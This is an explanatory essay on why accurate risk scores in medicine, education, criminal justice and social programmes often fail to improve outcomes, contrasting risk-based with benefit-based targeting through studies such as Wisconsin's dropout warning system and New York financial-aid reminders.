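# Why accurate risk prediction often fails to make interventions work

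## From a risk score to a better outcome

A risk score estimates how likely a bad outcome is for a person, a case or a system. Hospitals compute scores for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Schools compute them for dropping out, and courts for missing a trial date. The organisation flags any case that scores above a chosen threshold, and the flag should prompt an intervention, such as a phone call, a course of treatment, a tutor or a stay in jail. The aim is fewer deaths, dropouts or missed hearings, but a system can predict these well without making them less common. In the working paper *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) attribute part of this problem to organisations benchmarking the predictions but holding nobody accountable for the results.

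### Accuracy and the threshold

Predictive accuracy has two parts, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank people who have a bad outcome above people who do not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome was given a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random scores give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is agreement between the predicted probabilities and how often the outcome occurs. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 people with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome.

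A model can rank patients by risk accurately and still give them the wrong probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, its AUC was 0.91, which is very good, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged but steer even women at extreme risk away from the cancer operation.

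The threshold is a separate choice that can't be made statistically. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine such operations on benign tumours for each one on a cancer. At 5% the limit is nineteen, and at 40% it is three for every two cancers. With the threshold at 10%, ADNEX flagged 578 of the 894 women, of whom 414 had cancer and 164 did not. Another 20 women with cancer scored below the threshold.

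Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure called net benefit, which subtracts false positives from true positives and divides by the number of patients. Each false positive is weighted according to the decision threshold, and here counts as one ninth of a true positive. ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the advanced operation. About half of these women had cancer, so with that weighting operating on everyone was already a decent policy, and an excellent ranking improved on it by the equivalent of one or two correctly treated women per hundred. Van Calster and colleagues stress that good discrimination and calibration are not enough to conclude that a model should guide decisions. Even net benefit assumes that the intervention is worthwhile, which is reasonable for cancer surgery but much less so for a phone call to a struggling student.

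### The steps in between

A hospital might score patients at discharge and have a nurse phone those most likely to be readmitted within a month. For a call to prevent a readmission, the score has to identify a patient the staff were not already worried about, the nurse has to make the call, and the patient has to answer early enough to prevent the readmission. The help offered also has to work for that patient, who may need a carer at home more than a reminder about pills. Finally, the calls must do more good than harm, which they may not if they take the nurse away from sicker patients.

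A correct warning does not help if it comes too late for treatment to work. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) includes a simulation in which treatment pushes patients back towards health but cannot stop those who are already deteriorating too fast.

Leaving side effects out for the moment, simple multiplication gives the size of the gain:

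outcomes averted = people scored × share flagged × share of flagged who receive the intervention × average treatment effect among recipients

The treatment effect is the difference that the intervention makes to the outcome, compared with not intervening. Suppose the hospital scores 10,000 patients and flags 5% of them, which is 500. The nurse reaches 60% of those, or 300, and a call lowers the chance of readmission by 2 percentage points on average. The programme averts 6 readmissions. (That supposes that none of the 300 would have had a call anyway. If 100 of them would have, the score can take credit for only 4.)

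The AUC is not a term in this product. Suppose the hospital buys a better model. Without a call, 150 of the 500 patients it flags would have come back, compared with 100 of the 500 flagged by the old model. That is a real improvement and would show up on any benchmark. But if the newly flagged patients respond no better to the call than the ones they replaced, the effect stays at 2 points and the total stays at 6.

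| Change to the programme | Flagged | Reached | Effect (points) | Readmissions averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 500 | 300 | 2 | 6 |
| More accurate model, same response | 500 | 300 | 2 | 6 |
| Threshold lowered, same number of calls | 1,000 | 300 | 2 | 6 |
| Nurse reaches 90% of flagged patients | 500 | 450 | 2 | 9 |
| Call works half as well | 500 | 300 | 1 | 3 |

Planners often arrive at a more optimistic figure because they assume that an intervention removes the same proportion of any patient's risk. In the starting case the baseline risk (the risk without any intervention) is 20%, so a reduction of 2 points is a tenth of it. If a call also removed a tenth of a 30% risk, the effect would be 3 points and the better model would avert 9 readmissions. Sometimes there is evidence for such a proportion. *Prediction of pre-eclampsia in nulliparous women using routinely collected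 maternal characteristics* takes a 10% relative reduction from pooled randomised trials of aspirin and applies it to the women whom a model flags, to calculate the number of women to treat per case averted. Dividing that number by the share flagged gives the number to screen, which is the reciprocal of the identity above when every flagged woman takes the drug. Elsewhere the proportion is a guess, so the calculated benefit of accuracy follows from an assumption. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility*, for example, uses a 20% reduction and labels it hypothetical.

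The product also leaves out any harm the programme does. If being flagged does equally serious harm to one flagged patient in a hundred, whether or not the nurse gets through, the harm comes to 5 and the net gain is 1. Accuracy statistics may not reveal this harm. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) describe harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, in which a model performs well after deployment and patients do worse because of it. For example, if a patient gets less treatment because the model predicts a poor outcome, and then dies, the prediction looks accurate.

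### How much goes missing

Simulations built on hospital data give some idea of how much benefit is lost in practice. In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) studied a plan at Stanford Hospital to use predicted one-year mortality to prompt advance care planning conversations, in which patients record what care they would want if they became too ill to say. The model had an AUC of 0.86 against the judgement of an experienced palliative care nurse. In the best case, every correct flag led to a completed conversation. When 30% of suitable patients declined, the benefit fell to just under 75% of the best case. When staff had time for only one conversation a day, it fell to just under half. When a conversation took two days on average to arrange, about 75% of the benefit remained, because many patients had gone home first.

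A fairly mild combination of constraints (10% refusals, three conversations a day, two days to arrange each) left 66% of the best case. Following up missed patients after discharge, with success half the time, raised this to 76%. At every staffing level, follow-up gained more than adding capacity for one more inpatient conversation a day. The model was the same in all these cases. The simulation generously assumes that each completed conversation produces the full saving found in an earlier trial of palliative care consultations, so the last term of the identity stays at its best value throughout.

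Capacity also affects which model is best and, for a given set of scores, which threshold is best. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) imagine 100 people, each of whom asks for a service with probability 0.1 if left alone and 0.6 if flagged. Flagging the top 40 produces 30 requests. If there are 40 places, ten go unused, and flagging 60 people would be better. If there are 10 places and they go to requesters at random, people who need the service less take places from those who need it more, and the best policy is to flag only 30.

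Chan and colleagues then simulated the use of two sepsis models, with AUCs of 0.826 and 0.806, on records of 85,160 patient encounters in eight New York hospitals. When a physician assistant could check only 10 to 30 of 200 patients in a shift, staff would catch more sepsis cases in time using the model with the lower AUC, by 13.1% on average and 22.8% at most. The AUC averages over every possible threshold, but staff who can check so few patients use only the highest thresholds, where the model with the lower AUC ranked patients better. The response rates came from a clinician's estimates, and the outcome measured was timely treatment, so the study cannot show how many patients would have lived.

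*Aligning Data-Driven Predictors with Allocation* (2026) claims that the current mechanisms for allocating donor lungs, livers and kidneys cannot guarantee better outcomes than choosing recipients at random, though they may well do better in practice.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

Prediction is still useful, and for some decisions it is nearly all that matters. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes these decisions from ones that depend on what an action will cause. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day needs only the chance of rain. But a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain, which a forecast can't show.

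In their notation a decision X₀ yields a payoff π that also depends on an outcome Y. The value of doing a little more of X₀ is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of the decision, which depends on the outcome Y. An umbrella, for example, is very useful in a downpour and useless in sunshine, so estimating this term requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the decision's effect on the outcome, and estimating it requires a causal estimate. An umbrella does not change the weather, so its ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero. A rain dance does not directly keep anyone dry, so its ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and any value it has must come from its effect on the weather.

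Kleinberg and colleagues' real case is hip and knee replacement among older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme. Surgery improves life for as long as the patient lives, but recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year goes through the pain and expense without benefiting. Of 98,090 recipients in 2010, 4.2% died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 43.5% of the 1% whom a model rated riskiest. They estimate by simulation that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients of ordinary risk would avert 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. The large but measurable drawback is that surgery would be postponed for 38,533 people who would have lived long enough to benefit. The argument assumes that the riskiest patients are not the ones who gain most from a new joint. The researchers checked this only indirectly,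 by showing that doctor visits, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted mortality.

The decision to jail a defendant before trial looks similar. A defendant in jail cannot miss the trial and has little chance to commit another crime, so the effect of detention on those outcomes is close to certain, and the court mainly needs to predict who would offend if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that better predictions could lower every category of crime while also reducing the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. But courts also use these scores to decide who gets supervised release, which may mean a counsellor or an ankle monitor. Liu and colleagues point out that the effect of supervised release on reoffending is unclear, so a risk score alone cannot show which defendants it would help.

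Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) make the most ambitious case for prediction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They estimated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found benefits at no net cost to the government in each domain. They conclude that these results justify more development and careful evaluation, but do not by themselves show that anyone should scale up these programmes.

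Liu and colleagues formalize the distinction in what they call an interventional framework. Each person has two potential outcomes, Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it, and nobody ever observes both. Risk-based targeting picks the people with the worst expected Y(0), while benefit-based targeting picks those with the largest expected improvement from Y(0) to Y(1). The two approaches pick the same people when an intervention works so well on everyone that differences between people hardly matter. A possible example is the cash support that Los Angeles County has tried to direct to residents who a model predicts will become homeless, if the money is as effective as its designers hope. Otherwise treatment effects vary between people, and the decision requires a forecast of Y(1) as well as Y(0).

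A risk score is often not even a clean forecast of Y(0), because a model trained on past records learns people's risk under whatever help they happened to get. If a reform then reduces that risk, the model may keep predicting the old level. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) restates the framework and adds that targeting is only one way to improve outcomes. An organisation can also offer the service to everyone, pay for more of it or design a better one, and recent work suggests that expanding access often improves welfare more than making predictions more accurate.

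### Study designs

To learn whether a programme averted anything, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They do so mainly in four ways.

A randomised trial assigns people, staff or sites to a programme at random, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. It measures the effect of whatever is randomised. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomised whether a judge saw a defendant's risk score, so it measured the effect of showing the score, whatever the judge then did. A trial that gave tutors to a random half of flagged students would measure the effect of the tutoring.

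In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the programme, and the sites adopt it in random order until all have it. Hospital groups that plan to adopt a system everywhere like this design, but analysts must separate the programme's effect from other changes over the same months.

A regression discontinuity study compares people just above the threshold with people just below it, who are nearly alike except that only those above were flagged. It can be convincing without random assignment, but it measures the effect only near the threshold, not among people with the highest scores.

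A before-and-after study compares outcomes before and after the programme's launch. It is common and costs little to run, but it is the weakest of these designs because new staff, a different mix of patients or a mild winter can change outcomes in ways that look like an effect of the programme.

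## Why the people at highest risk may not gain the most

Risk-based and benefit-based targeting rank the same people by different quantities. Let X stand for whatever an organisation knows about a person before it acts, such as age, grades or past hospital admissions, and let Y be 1 if the bad outcome happens and 0 if it does not. As before, Y(0) and Y(1) are the outcomes without and with the intervention. The baseline risk of people with characteristics x is

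r(x) = E[Y(0) | X = x]

where E means the average over everyone with those characteristics. Their conditional average treatment effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

When an intervention lowers the risk of a bad outcome, τ(x) is negative, so it is easier to talk about the benefit b(x) = −τ(x), the amount by which the risk falls. Risk-based targeting gives the available places to the people with the highest r(x), while benefit-based targeting gives them to the people with the highest b(x).

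Most organisations rank people by risk, r(x), as Wisconsin's schools do with their dropout-warning system. They can estimate r(x) from old records before the intervention exists. To estimate the benefit of the intervention, b(x), they have to compare people who got it with similar people who did not.

Risk and benefit are only loosely connected. An intervention can't prevent more failures than would have happened without it, so the benefit b(x) is never larger than the risk r(x). This is a good reason not to spend much on people at very low risk, but it doesn't imply that people at very high risk will benefit much. They have plenty of room for improvement, yet the intervention may not help them.

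Suppose a college has 3,000 students in three equal groups and can give 1,000 of them a mentor.

| Group of 1,000 | Failure rate without a mentor | Failure rate with a mentor | Effect (points) | Failures averted if the group gets all 1,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 70% | 69% | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 40% | 32% | 8 | 80 |
| Low risk | 5% | 4% | 1 | 10 |

Risk-based targeting gives every place to the high-risk group and averts 10 failures, while benefit-based targeting gives them to the middle group and averts 80. A lottery among all 3,000 students would avert about 33, so targeting by risk does worse here than choosing students at random, even though the risk score is accurate. A score that put every student in the right group would be perfectly calibrated and have an AUC of about 0.81, roughly the same as the sepsis models in the New York simulation.

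The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. Students in the high-risk group may be failing because they work nights or are ill, and a mentor changes neither. The choice of rule matters less as the number of places grows. With 2,000 places, both rules would prevent 90 failures.

### Where on the risk scale the effect is largest

Statisticians often model an intervention as having a constant effect in log-odds. The odds of an outcome with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the model is

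log(p/(1 − p)) = α(x) + βT

where T is 1 for people who get the intervention and 0 for everyone else. The term α(x) differs from person to person and sets the baseline, while β is the same for all. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by about β × p(1 − p). The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is one half and only 0.0475 when p is 5% or 95%. The same push therefore moves a person at even odds about five times as far as a person whose outcome is nearly settled.

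Suppose a student files a form whenever the benefit seems to outweigh the bother. A reminder that slightly reduces the bother changes the decision only for students who saw the two as nearly equal, and such students are most common where the chance of filing is near one half. An intervention with a larger effect changes the most decisions where the chance of filing is as far below one half without it as it is above one half with it.

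A constant effect in log-odds is an assumption, and other assumptions put the largest benefit elsewhere. In *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a treatment that halves everyone's risk. Its effect in percentage points keeps growing as baseline risk rises, but a model that assumes a constant effect in log-odds would wrongly place the largest benefit among people at medium risk. They suspect that many clinical treatments don't have a constant effect in log-odds.

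| Baseline risk | Effect of halving the odds (points) | Effect of halving the risk (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 30% | 12.4 | 15 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 25 |
| 70% | 16.2 | 35 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 47.5 |

The two assumptions predict nearly the same benefit at low risk, but at 95% risk their predictions differ tenfold, so a planner who can only help the riskiest people needs to know which is closer to the truth. Neither explains the college example, because even halving the odds would help students at 70% risk slightly more than students at 40%. The middle group can gain eight times as much only if mentoring lowers the log-odds less for high-risk students, and a planner can't learn from a risk score whether it does.

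### Reminders for students in New York

American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science organisation, ran two randomised trials of reminders with over 53,000 community college students who had not yet renewed. All of them got their college's usual emails, and the treatment groups also got a series of texts and emails that told them where to find help, pointed out that many people finish in half an hour, and warned that they would probably pay more for college if they did not renew. The extra messages raised the share who filed by the June priority deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 (6.4 percentage points) and from 38% to 50% in 2018 (12.1 points).

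In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024) used the trials to work out which students the colleges should have reminded if they could remind only some. They estimated each student's treatment effect with a causal forest. This algorithm splits students into groups by characteristics such as age, grades and credits earned, looking for splits that make the effect of the reminders differ as much as possible between groups. It repeats this 3,000 times on different random samples. To estimate the effect for one student, it compares reminded and unreminded students who were often grouped with that student.

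Athey and colleagues compared targeting rules using data from 22,192 students in the 2017 trial, which put half of its students in the control group, versus only 14% in 2018. Because the trial assigned reminders at random, they could estimate the result of any rule from the students whose treatment matched it. They built each rule on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth so that no student's own outcome affected that student's rank.

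Without reminders, 36.5% of these students would have filed on time. Reminding the half who were least likely to file would have raised this to around 38.5%. Reminding the half for whom the causal forest estimated the largest effects would have raised it to 41.2%.

| Half of the students who get reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| Least likely to file | Less than a third |
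| Chosen at random | A half |
| Largest effects, by causal forest | 68% |
| Largest effects, by constant log-odds model | About 75% |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked considerably worse than choosing students at random. Reminders still had some effect on students who had dropped out during the year, but a smaller one. More generally, a text message was unlikely to change the minds of students who were very unlikely to file.

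Prediction was still useful here. The best rule started from a prediction of how likely each student was to file without reminders, and added a single number from the trial, the average effect in log-odds. It put students with intermediate chances first and those with the lowest chances last. It may not be better than the causal forest, because their margins of error overlap. Starting with the students most likely to file also did well. But Athey and colleagues point out that a planner could have plausibly argued for starting with either the most likely or the least likely students, and it took an experiment to show which was better.

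The outcome in these trials was whether students met a non-binding deadline, not whether they stayed in college. Reminders are also so cheap that a college might as well send them to everyone. The ranking is more useful for deciding who should get an hour of an adviser's time, or who needs something other than a text message.

### Customers and jobseekers

Subscription companies, early users of this kind of targeting, predict which customers are about to leave and offer them a discount or a better plan. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) analysed two field experiments and found that the customers most likely to leave were not necessarily the best ones to contact. The American Marketing Association reports that choosing customers by their sensitivity to the offer cut departures by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points, while choosing those at highest risk sometimes increased departures (*Eva Ascarza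 Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*).

Contacting customers can increase departures because some stay only as long as nobody reminds them what they are paying. Columbia Business School's *Some Customers Are Best Left Alone* describes an earlier experiment in which a company suggested new plans to its subscribers. Some realised how much they were spending and cancelled, and others may have started looking at competitors. Departures were highest among people with erratic or falling usage and large charges for exceeding their plan. For such people b(x) is negative. Falling usage would also tend to raise a customer's risk score, so a company that calls its highest-risk customers first could start with the people it is most likely to lose by calling.

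By contrast, Kentucky's programme for the unemployed worked, but its risk score contributed little. Under a system set up in 1993, American states predict which people claiming unemployment insurance will be out of work longest, and require them to use job-search services or risk losing their benefits. Kentucky scored claimants from 1 to 20. The people its model selected drew 78.3% of the benefits available to them, compared with 66.6% for those picked at random and about 93% for those picked with perfect foresight.

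Local offices filled their places from the highest score down. When an office reached a score with more claimants than remaining places, a random draw decided who had to attend reemployment services. These draws created a small randomised trial, with 1,236 claimants who had to attend and 745 who did not. Black, Smith and colleagues (2003), in *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?*, found that the requirement cut time on benefits by about 2.2 weeks and raised earnings in the following year by $1,054. Benefit payments fell by $143 per claimant, which implies a cut nearer 0.85 weeks, and the researchers suspect that the records overstate the weeks. Running the system cost about $12 per claimant.

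Much of the effect came before anyone had received a service. About 13% of the claimants who had to attend stopped claiming after the first two weeks, when the letter about the requirement was due, compared with 4% of the others. The prospect of compulsory workshops seems to have persuaded some people who could find work to do so.

If the score had been a good guide to who would benefit, the effect should have grown with it, but Black and colleagues found little sign of any systematic relationship between the two. In a 2002 version of the paper, they also reported that the effect was largest for people who would otherwise have been on benefits for a moderate time. That fits the explanation about the letter, because people with no job to go to cannot start work sooner to avoid a nuisance. The test was not strong, though, because it covered fewer than 2,000 people and the cut-off scores varied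 mainly between offices, so comparing scores partly meant comparing offices.

### The difficulty of estimating effects

The college in the example knew the effect of mentoring on each group. A real college would have to estimate it, which is much harder than estimating risk. Suppose it ran a trial with 1,000 students in each group and gave mentors to half of each group. The 30-point gap in baseline risk between the high-risk and middle groups would be ten times its standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies by chance. The 7-point gap in effects would be less than twice its standard error, so the college could easily mistake it for chance variation, even though it determines whether the programme averts 10 failures or 80.

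In real programmes, researchers also have to consider dozens of characteristics instead of three groups. The more finely they divide people, the fewer there are in each group to compare, and the more a ranking by estimated effect reflects chance. In the New York trials, the real differences in effect were 55% to 79% as large as the causal forest predicted, depending on the year and the data used.

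The best argument for continuing to use baseline risk comes from Philipona and colleagues, who simulated trials with 500 to 5,000 participants and compared two ways of predicting who benefits. Effect modelling lets each characteristic alter the treatment effect separately. Risk modelling combines the characteristics into a baseline risk, then estimates from the trial how the effect changes with that risk. Risk modelling was more accurate in most of the simulations, even when its assumptions were not fully met, though its advantage was smaller in larger trials. Its main weakness is that it misses characteristics that alter the effect without altering the risk, but Philipona and colleagues think these are rare.

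Risk modelling uses a trial to find the range of risk scores where an intervention works best, which may not be the highest. In New York, the intervention worked best for people with scores in the middle. If an intervention removes a similar share of everyone's risk, it will work best for those with the highest scores, and risk-based targeting will be right.

Some estimates of the advantage of ranking people by expected benefit instead of risk are so large that there is reason to doubt them. *Machine-learning-based high-benefit approach versus conventional high-risk approach in blood pressure management* (Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa, 2023) used two trials that randomised 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target of 120 or 140 mmHg. Applying the lower target to everyone with a pressure of at least 130 reduced cardiovascular problems over three years by an average of 1.65 percentage points,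 compared with 9.36 points for applying it to everyone a causal forest predicted would benefit. About a fifth of the people with a pressure of at least 130 did not benefit from the lower target.

*The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports a similar result when a cardiovascular risk score replaced blood pressure. Inoue also notes that SPRINT, one of the two trials, found a 25% relative reduction in risk overall. At that rate, a gain of 9.36 points would require a baseline risk of about 37% over three years. Either the people the forest selected respond far better than average, or the estimate is too high. The 2023 paper recommends validation in future research, which would mean using the rule on new patients and measuring their outcomes.

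Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, runs a Transitions Program to reduce hospital readmissions. It offers patients weekly phone calls for 30 days after discharge and a check of their medicines. The programme at first served only patients with a predicted risk of readmission above 25%. Kaiser Permanente's *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients* reports that the programme was associated with a 10% lower risk of readmission among high-risk patients between 2010 and 2018. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that predicted risk was a workable way to choose patients for this service.

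Kaiser then wanted to extend the programme to patients with a predicted risk below 25%, but there were far too many to call them all. It ranked them by predicted benefit, which it estimated as the difference between the predictions of two models, one of patients discharged before the programme began at their hospital and one of patients discharged afterwards. *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning* (Escobar, Flagg and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomised 9,959 of the lower-risk patients with high predicted benefit, at 19 hospitals, to the programme or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the programme group and 8.2% of the usual-care group were back in hospital. The risk ratio was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.07), so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none.

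Taken at face value, the difference is about one readmission prevented for every 200 patients. A 10% relative reduction in a 25% risk would prevent one for every 40. The low-risk patients could gain little, however well the model selected among them.

Escobar and colleagues also cite a fall in the ratio of observed to expected readmissions, from 0.97 before the trial to 0.79 during it. Little of this fall can be due to the programme, because the half of the patients assigned to usual care did almost as well as the other half. More importantly, every patient in the trial had been selected for high predicted benefit, so the trial could show whether the programme helps such patients, but not whether selecting patients by predicted risk would have worked better or worse.

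Case managers also weakened the test by overriding the random assignment, often because a patient already had similar support or needed something more specialised. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier pilot in which caseworkers largely ignored a tool that recommended employment programmes based on their estimated effect. Most hospitals still only predict risk. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) developed a readmission model to help nurses plan discharges. They warn that its ranking does not identify which patients a particular intervention will help.

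### Helping the worst-off first

Even if an organisation knew every effect exactly, it might be right to serve the people at highest risk first. In the college example, this means averting 10 failures instead of 80. Someone could defend that choice by arguing that students in the high-risk group have had fewer chances than the others, or that failing will hurt them more because they have no family money to fall back on. Counting failures treats them all as equally bad. But to prefer the high-risk group for these reasons, one has to think that preventing one failure there is worth more than preventing eight in the middle group.

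Economists handle this trade-off with a function W that turns a household's consumption into a measure of welfare. W rises more slowly as consumption grows, so an extra dollar is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one. If y₀ is what a household would consume without help and Δ is the effect of helping it, the gain in welfare is approximately

W′(y₀) × Δ

where W′ is the value of a little more consumption at that level. Ranking households by need uses only y₀, and ranking them by benefit uses only Δ. A planner who cares about both should rank them by the product.

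*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) examines a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya. GiveDirectly gave poor households in randomly chosen villages about $1,000 each, three quarters of a typical household's annual spending. Using results for 4,749 households, the researchers predicted how much each would consume without the money and how much the money would raise its consumption. They compared the most deprived half with the half predicted to gain most, though a household could be in both. Consumption per person was 45% lower in the most deprived half, but the effect of the transfer on household consumption was 64% larger in the half predicted to gain most.

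On those averages, favouring the most deprived half makes sense only if an extra shilling is worth more than 1.64 times as much to them. But the planner can also pick individual households that are both poor and likely to gain, instead of choosing between whole halves. When Haushofer and colleagues analysed this option with conventional assumptions about the value of redistribution, the households chosen always included at least as many of those with the most to gain as of those that were most deprived. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

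Whether the most deprived households gain the most depends on which outcome the planner wants to improve. Haushofer and colleagues found some evidence that the most deprived households gained more on an index of food security. Larger households tended to gain more from the transfer in total, but every household got the same amount of money, so a per-person measure favours smaller ones. When the researchers looked at total food consumption instead, there was again a trade-off between reaching the most deprived households and reaching those that would gain the most.

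The poorest households may gain little from a cash transfer because they lack the land, skills or access to credit to invest it, and these may be the same things that keep them poor. Always giving cash to the people with the largest expected gains would then exclude these households. Haushofer and colleagues suggest treating anti-poverty programmes as a portfolio, with cash for those who can make the most of it and separate help to remove the barriers that others face. Inoue similarly argues that in medicine, finding patients who are at high risk but benefit little from a treatment is a reason to look for another treatment for them.

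This seems a better way to respect the claims of the worst-off than giving them priority for a service that hardly helps them. If mentoring harms nobody, 990 of the 1,000 high-risk students in the example pass or fail as they would have without it. The case for putting the worst-off first is stronger when a service helps them less than it helps others but still substantially.

Sometimes the people at highest risk do gain the most. When Oregon offered public health insurance to people on low incomes in a randomised experiment, the average effect on blood pressure was not significant. Inoue describes a later analysis that used a causal forest and found an improvement among people who had spent little or nothing on healthcare beforehand. Another analysis found that the insurance reduced the risk of depression most among older people with extensive health problems.

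## When the score adds little to what is already known

Even when the people at highest risk are the right ones to help, a risk score improves outcomes only if it helps staff make better choices than they would have made without it. A teacher in a small town may already know which students are struggling, and a state education department knows which schools have the lowest graduation rates. Wisconsin's dropout-warning system produced accurate scores but added little to this kind of knowledge.

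### Wisconsin's early warning system

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012. About 6,000 students a year were dropping out at the time, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*. The system estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school within four years. It used more than 40 variables, including the student's test scores, attendance, suspensions, changes of school, race, disability and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, as well as the size and average test scores of the student's year group.

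In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), students describe a list that each school received twice a year, with a colour beside each student's name: green for low risk, yellow for moderate and red for high. The department set the threshold at a 78.5% chance of graduating on time and allowed a margin of error, usually about 3 percentage points, around each student's predicted chance. Students were labelled red if the whole margin fell below the threshold, green if it was all above, and yellow otherwise. About 11% of students were red and 6% yellow.

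High-school counsellors mainly used the lists to decide which new students to look at first. The department recommended starting with the red group, but Liu and colleagues note that it did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically collect data on what schools did.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions against the outcomes of about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of the green group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the yellow group and just under 70% of the red group. The AUC was 0.80. The scores were poorly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances of graduating, but students with higher scores did graduate more often.

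The scores understated White students' chances of graduating more than those of non-White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students closer to 60%. If a school ranked everyone on one list, a counsellor starting with the lowest scores would therefore have reached White students before equally at-risk non-White students, although one aim of the system was to narrow racial gaps.

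### The effect of a red label

To find out whether the labels helped, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design. Let u be the top of a student's margin of error. The effect they estimated was

τ = E[Y(red) − Y(yellow) | u = 0.785]

where Y is 1 if the student graduates on time and 0 otherwise. They took the 1,888 students whose u lay within 0.01 of the threshold, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the lines at the threshold. They included only students in districts that had logged on to the system at least once a year, as about two thirds of districts did.

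A red label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.0 to 11.6. The estimate is too imprecise to establish a benefit or rule one out. A gain of 5 points would be substantial, roughly the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade. If the estimate held for everyone with a red label, about 340 more students would graduate on time each year, with an interval from about 140 fewer to 830 more.

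The standard error was about 3.5 points, so a study of this size would usually fail to detect even a real gain of 5 points. The estimate also depends on how close to the threshold students had to be to be included. It was 5.7 points when the researchers halved that range and 2.4 when they doubled it, and both confidence intervals included zero. The study compared red labels with yellow ones, so it does not measure the effect of a red label relative to having no warning system.

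Perdomo and colleagues also looked for effects that a comparison at the threshold would miss. If the warnings had changed students' outcomes, a student's old score and label might help to predict graduation even when added to all the data used to produce them. Adding them raised the AUC only from 0.862 to 0.863. This test is weaker than the threshold comparison because it relies on chance differences between the models from year to year.

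The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system on 12 October 2023 to explore tools that would better meet schools' needs.

### Choosing schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues argue that even if schools' help worked, Wisconsin did not need individual scores to decide who should get it.

The argument assumes that a service helps all students equally, except those already almost certain to graduate. For example, if a service raises any student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, a student with a 60% chance and a student with an 80% chance both gain the full 5 points. A student with a 97% chance can gain only 3, so a place given to that student is partly wasted. On this assumption, a targeting rule only needs to avoid students who are almost certain to graduate, rather than find those at greatest risk.

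The researchers then tested whether school and district data could do that. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, including local incomes and spending per student. They tested both on about 40,000 other students and looked at the 11% whom each model rated least likely to graduate.

| The 11% rated least likely to graduate | Using all data | Using school and district data only |
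|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores (standard deviations below average) | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

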